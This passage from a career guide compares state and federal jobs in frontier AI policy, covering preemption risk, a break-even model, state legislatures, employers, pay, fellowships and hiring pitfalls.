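A state law achieves more if it has time to operate before Congress overrides it. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If Congress displaced it at the start of 2028, the public would still have had two years of safety frameworks and incident reporting. That is a large part of the period that matters for someone who expects the key decisions about AI within three to five years. Companies might also keep some of the practices they had developed.

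If Congress copies the text, the protection continues under federal enforcement. Most of the credit then goes to whoever introduced the idea. This is another reason to work on new provisions instead of near-copies of SB 53.

Under a federal floor, a stricter state law stays fully in force, and even a state law that the floor displaces may have helped to set the minimum. This is the best outcome for state work, and it favours ambitious bills over cautious ones.

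### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how these possibilities combine. Let S be the value of a state job if federal law never displaces the resulting state law, and F the value of the federal job. Let q be the probability of displacement, and r the share of S, from 0 to 1, that remains if it happens. Career capital counts towards r because the worker keeps it whatever Congress does.

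With probability 1 − q the state post is worth S, and with probability q it is worth rS. Its expected value is therefore

S(1 − q) + rSq = S[1 − q(1 − r)].

The state post wins when this exceeds F. For r below 1, rearranging gives

q < (1 − F/S)/(1 − r).

In an invented example, S = 10 and F = 6. The units are arbitrary, and only the ratio matters.

| Share that survives (r) | The state post wins if q is |
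|---|---|
| 0 | below 40% |
| 0.4 | below 67% |
| 0.9 | anything up to 100% |

In the last row the formula gives 400%, an impossible probability, because even certain displacement would leave the state post worth 9, more than the federal post's 6. In this example, once r is above 0.6 (F divided by S), the chance of displacement no longer affects which post is worth more. What would survive therefore deserves as much thought as whether Congress will act.

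If F exceeds S, the state post is never the better choice. With the values reversed, so that S = 6 and F = 10, the state post is worth at most 6 even with no risk of displacement, and any risk lowers that. People whose best federal offer is better than their best state offer can therefore ignore preemption. The exception would be if federal copying made the state work worth more than before, but capping r at 1 excludes that case from the model.

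The threshold is sensitive to the gap in value between the two jobs. With S = 10 and r = 0.4, raising F from 6 to 9 cuts it from 67% to 17%. So a small error in judging the jobs can matter more than a large error in predicting whether Congress will override state law.

The model also treats F as fixed, which is probably wrong. The more likely Congress is to pass a law, the more a federal staffer can do to shape it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the federal post is worth 6 if Congress does nothing and 10 if it passes a law that displaces the state's. Its expected value is 6 + 4q. With S = 10 and r = 0.4, the state post's expected value is 10 − 6q. The two posts have equal value when q = 40%, well below the 67% in the table.

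Both q and r depend on the post. A bill on frontier transparency or audits has a higher q than one on liability or whistleblowers, at least if Congress follows the FRONTIER Act. Estimates of q should cover only the years when the state law would have done most of its good.

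## Choosing a post, getting hired and moving on

The break-even calculation compares two specific jobs, which most people have to find first. Finding a state job means choosing a state and then an employer.

### Which state

80,000 Hours' list of California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington is older than the Illinois audit law, so the table adds Illinois.

| State | Party in control before the November 2026 elections | Regular session in 2027 | Frontier AI law |
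|---|---|---|---|
| California | Democrats | January to mid-September | SB 53 |
| New York | Democrats | January to early June | RAISE Act |
| Illinois | Democrats | January to the end of May | SB 315 |
| Washington | Democrats | 105 days from January | None |
| Texas | Republicans | 140 days from January | None |
| Florida | Republicans | 60 days from March | None |

In each of the six states, one party held the governorship and both chambers. Many state legislatures also have no filibuster, as Brookings points out, so a majority can pass most bills without the other party. Working for the majority therefore matters even more than it does in Congress.

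Few frontier AI bills are pending anywhere in December 2026. All six states start a new legislature around the turn of the year, and unfinished bills lapse. Job-seekers can look at what legislators file in January and February, and until then at what the same legislators did last session.

California and New York are still the strongest choices, because each has a frontier law to carry out and legislators who know the subject. California also has the most staff per legislator, with roughly 2,000 people serving 120 members, while Washington State has fewer than 1,000 for 147. Sacramento will have more openings, but a technical person in Olympia may be the only one on the legislature's staff.

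Illinois now belongs on the list, probably in third place. Its agency must prepare in 2027 for audits that begin in 2028, and its legislators have just passed the strictest of the three laws. The main drawback is that Illinois has gone furthest on audits, one of the subjects the FRONTIER Act would restrict.

Whether Texas or Florida is a good place to work depends on the applicant's politics. Both states have huge markets but no law on frontier AI, and the AI statute that Texas passed in 2025 mostly bans certain deliberate misuses. A Republican who worries about catastrophic risk would have little competition there, could work for the majority party, and would have much more influence than in Sacramento.

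Legislative calendars also differ by state. California's staff work all year, and legislators have months to negotiate a bill, as Scott Wiener did when he added the main duties to SB 53 in July. Texas legislators meet for five months every two years, and 80,000 Hours warns of "long, brutal hours" during that time. Some jobs in state legislatures last only for the session, which can suit an academic on leave but is a poor arrangement for someone who needs a steady income. A bill that fails in Texas in May 2027 must normally wait until January 2029, a serious delay for anyone who expects the key decisions about AI to come soon.

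### Which employer

Different employers influence a bill at different stages. A legislator's personal staff are involved from the start, when they help decide which bills to introduce and meet the outside groups that want those bills. They also look for co-authors and prepare the legislator for hearings. These jobs suit new graduates, who will also have to cover subjects unrelated to AI.

Committee staff take over once a bill reaches a hearing. In California their job title is usually "consultant", a useful search term. They analyse bills and negotiate amendments, so the work suits lawyers and people who have spent a session or two in a legislature. Lawyers can also join the office that drafts bills for all members, but its staff only turn other people's policy choices into legal text.

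The governor's staff usually have the most influence on a bill near the end, when they negotiate changes and advise the governor on whether to veto it. These posts are few and tend to go to experienced people the governor's circle already trusts. Gavin Newsom and Ron DeSantis have both reached their term limits, so new governors will be choosing staff in California and Florida this winter.

Advocacy groups can work on a bill from start to finish and campaign for it openly. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* credits advocates with a "crucial role" in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The work suits organisers and lawyers who like negotiating. Its weakness is funding, as the closure of the Center for AI Policy showed.

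Agencies do most of their work after the governor signs a bill. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break the law, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law every year, according to the Governor of California (2025).

New York's RAISE office has a budget of $9 million. Agencies are usually the best fit for engineers, because they need people who can judge whether a company's incident report makes technical sense.

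If Congress displaced California's reporting rules, the Office of Emergency Services could lose its role. A lawyer in the attorney general's office would probably still have frontier AI work, because the FRONTIER Act gives state attorneys general a part in enforcement.

### Pay, hours and hiring rules

State agencies pay specialists better than many people expect. In spring 2026, California's attorney general advertised for a technical adviser at $114,000 to $153,000 and a technology attorney at $144,000 to $193,000. Both jobs included enforcing SB 53. The adviser needed three years of technical experience, and the attorney needed a California law licence. New York offered $172,787 to $213,995 for the deputy director of its RAISE office. These vacancies have closed, but their salaries are a fair guide to what similar jobs will pay.

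A specialist who enters a federal agency at GS-13, a common grade for experienced staff, starts at about $120,000 in Washington. Congress pays beginners much less. The House set a minimum salary of $45,000 for full-time staff in 2022, and 80,000 Hours still describes entry-level pay there as notoriously low.

States also pay new graduates less. New York State's *2026 Excelsior Service Fellowship Program* (2025) offers $70,000 to $75,000 to people with a new master's degree and $80,000 to those with a new doctorate or law degree. The Colorado Attorney General pays $65,000 to new law graduates on a one-year cybersecurity fellowship that can include advice on AI.

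Congressional staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session. State legislative staff work similar hours in session and have quieter months afterwards. At both levels, aides can lose their jobs when their legislator retires or loses an election, or because of redistricting. Career civil servants have much more job security but usually advance slowly, so 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a junior federal civil service post.

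Promotion is probably fastest in Congress for people who do well there. New staff in a state office may get real responsibility in their first month, but a small office has few senior posts, so someone who wants a bigger job after two years may have to change employers.

Most federal posts require US citizenship, though some congressional offices can hire permanent residents. Posts that need a security clearance can take many months to start, and current drug use, including marijuana, generally rules an applicant out. State rules vary by employer. State posts are easier to fit around family ties, since California's attorney general offered a choice of four cities and New York a choice of two.

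Jobs in Congress are almost always partisan, as are most jobs with individual state legislators and governors. Agencies and central research offices usually hire without regard to party.

### State fellowships

A fixed-term policy fellowship is often the easiest way into government work for scientists and engineers, because many don't require policy experience. By May 2026, twelve states had launched science and technology fellowships and seven more were setting them up, according to *STPP* (2026), an article from the University of Michigan's Ford School.

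The California Council on Science and Technology runs the state's best-known programme, in Sacramento. It pays a base salary of $70,304 and accepts citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. The Vanderbilt University School of Medicine lists 2 March as the closing date for the 2026 round, so anyone interested in the next one may want to start looking now.

The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Call for Applications* describes a longer, better-paid fellowship in New York. Its six fellows earn $85,000 a year for two years, take regular coursework in the first year and write a policy proposal in the second.

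| State programme | Length | Minimum qualification | Where fellows work | Latest known round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (CCST) | One year | PhD | Legislature or executive branch | Began November 2026 |
| New York | Two years | PhD | Governor's office, legislature or agencies | Applications closed January 2026 |
| Colorado | One year, sometimes two | PhD, or a master's and two to three years' work | Legislature's research staff | First fellows began in autumn 2025 |
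| Pennsylvania | One year | Master's | House Health Committee | Health post from September 2026 |
| West Virginia | Six months in 2024 | PhD in 2024 | Legislature | Advertised in 2026 |
| Michigan | One year, sometimes two | PhD | Legislature's research staff or a state agency | AI post closed August 2026 |

The newer programmes vary a good deal in how closely they deal with AI bills, and Colorado's looks the most useful. The Institute for Science & Policy's *New Fellowship Brings a Nonpartisan Science Bench to the Colorado Legislature* (2025) lists an AI and technology fellow among the first four, who had a master's degree in public policy. The fellows serve all 100 legislators. According to the institute, they must be citizens or permanent residents, and their year runs from October to September, so they are in place before the session opens.

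Pennsylvania's fellow has an excellent position working with a committee, but COPA-STEP's *2026-2027 Pennsylvania Legislative Science and Technology Policy Fellowship* covers health policy. In West Virginia, WV STeP fellows write short research notes for legislators, sometimes comparing what other states have done. The programme had two fellows when the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *State Level Science & Technology Policy Fellowships* listed it in 2024.

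Michigan planned to put its first two fellows in the legislature's nonpartisan research bureau. But Arizona State University's *Michigan Science, Technology, and Public Policy Fellowship Seeks AI Expert* describes an AI post in the Department of Environment, Great Lakes, and Energy. That fellow may learn a lot about state government but is unlikely to spend much time on frontier AI developers.

The best match for AI safety was a separate CCST post at California's Department of Technology, which recommends changes to SB 53. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed it for a mid-career AI expert, with pay of $90,000 to $110,000 and a term from May 2026 to June 2027. The work includes advising on frontier AI safety and contributing to legislative reports. The fellow can work remotely within California.

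People without a graduate degree can apply to the *CA Senate Fellowship Program*, which places them in California state senators' offices for 11 months. They need a bachelor's degree and a GPA of at least 2.5. Applications for the group that started in October 2026 closed on 8 December 2025, so students should apply in their final year.

The National Conference of State Legislatures' *Technology Fellow* (2026) describes a senior research job, despite the title, for someone with at least seven years' experience, at a salary of $102,886. The fellow advises legislators and staff in every state on AI and other technology, and may not advocate for any policy.

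### Getting hired in Washington

Two fellowships stand out for technical people who prefer Washington. TechCongress places people with technical backgrounds in Congress, usually for about a year, which makes it the more direct choice for work on legislation. Horizon Fellowship placements last up to two years and can also be in the executive branch. Stipends and eligibility rules change between rounds, so applicants should check the current call.

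The winter of 2026–27 is also a good time for Democrats to apply to Congress directly. Newly elected members are hiring, and people who worked on a winning campaign have an advantage in getting those jobs. The majority usually controls about two-thirds of a House committee's staff budget, so Democratic committee staffs should grow sharply in January, and many Republican committee aides will need new jobs.

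For both state and federal jobs, 80,000 Hours suggests writing publicly about AI policy and talking to many people. It says 20 to 30 informal conversations are not unusual for someone trying to break into a new part of Washington. State applicants probably need fewer, because the field is smaller, but they should talk to someone who knows the office they are applying to. The Secure AI Project has offered to advise applicants for the California and New York enforcement posts and to recommend promising candidates.

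Application forms also need to be filled in carefully. On California's form for the technical adviser post, applicants had to give their years of experience in various skills, and they could be rejected automatically. Applicants with a PhD should count the relevant years of it as experience.

### Does state experience carry over?

Contacts from one state may be of little use in Washington, but knowledge of frontier AI law should be more useful there, because the FRONTIER Act borrows so much from state laws. An aide who negotiated SB 53 already knows the arguments congressional staff are now having over definitions, reporting deadlines and internal use.

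Little public evidence shows how often state staff move to federal jobs. CCST lists both state and federal government among the places its fellows go next, so the move is possible. Nathan Calvin went the other way, from the US Senate to advocacy on state bills. Politicians' careers are easier to follow, and in 2026 the legislators who wrote the California and New York laws both ran for Congress.

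Scott Wiener won the race for California's 11th district after Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, conceded (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). He takes over Nancy Pelosi's seat in January, although Pelosi had endorsed Chan (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*).

Alex Bores lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, Micah Lasher led him by 39% to 35% (Washington Examiner, *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*, 2026). Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent $7.6 million against Bores. But groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry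 family feud*, 2026).

It is hard to say whether the RAISE Act helped or hurt Bores. It attracted powerful opponents, but it also brought him money and national attention that few state legislators get. Lasher had other advantages, including endorsements from the retiring congressman and Governor Kathy Hochul. He had worked for Hochul (City & State, 2026) before he entered the state legislature and then won the congressional nomination with her support.

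These races are better evidence about politicians' careers than about aides'. Wiener was an established politician before he wrote any AI bill, and two campaigns are too few to show how much an AI record helps a candidate. The clearest benefit to staff is indirect, since a House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff and Wiener has good reason to want some who know SB 53. Aides who stay in Sacramento will have to find another employer there.

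Some people may want to run for office. 80,000 Hours notes that fewer than 10% of House members in recent years had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so a technical candidate would offer unusual expertise. Bores lost his race despite having worked as a computer engineer.

### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to join an office that doesn't work on AI bills. States passed 345 technology laws in 2025, according to CSMaP, but few concerned frontier developers, so the phrase "technology policy" in a job advert is weak evidence that the job involves them. Applicants can look up which bills the legislator wrote and which committees they sit on. In an interview, they can ask what the office changed in an AI bill last session and who handled it. If nobody can name a bill, the job probably doesn't involve AI legislation.

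Starting late is a problem mainly in states with short legislative sessions. Texas stops accepting most bills on the 60th day of its session, which is 12 March in 2027, so someone who starts in April can only work on bills that others have filed. California's filing deadline usually falls in the second half of February, but it matters less because legislators can rewrite a bill later, as they did with SB 53. Before accepting an offer, a candidate should ask which bills will still be open to amendment on their first day.

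State work can also leave a person with contacts in only one capital. Having every useful contact in the same building after six months is a warning sign. Staff can reduce the risk by comparing drafts with colleagues in other states and by helping congressional offices that ask how a state law works. Encode and the Secure AI Project have both worked in more than one state, so this is less of a problem for their staff.

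Some people become identified with a party without meaning to. A donation, an internship or membership in a partisan student group can close off jobs with the other party, and a year in one legislator's office usually does. People who want to be able to work for either party should look at nonpartisan placements such as Colorado's before they take a partisan job.

Anyone planning to move from government to advocacy should read the ethics rules first. The New York State Senate bars its fellows from directly lobbying the state legislature for two years after they leave. A fellow who hoped to join a group like Encode and work on the next New York bill would have to do other work there until the ban ended.
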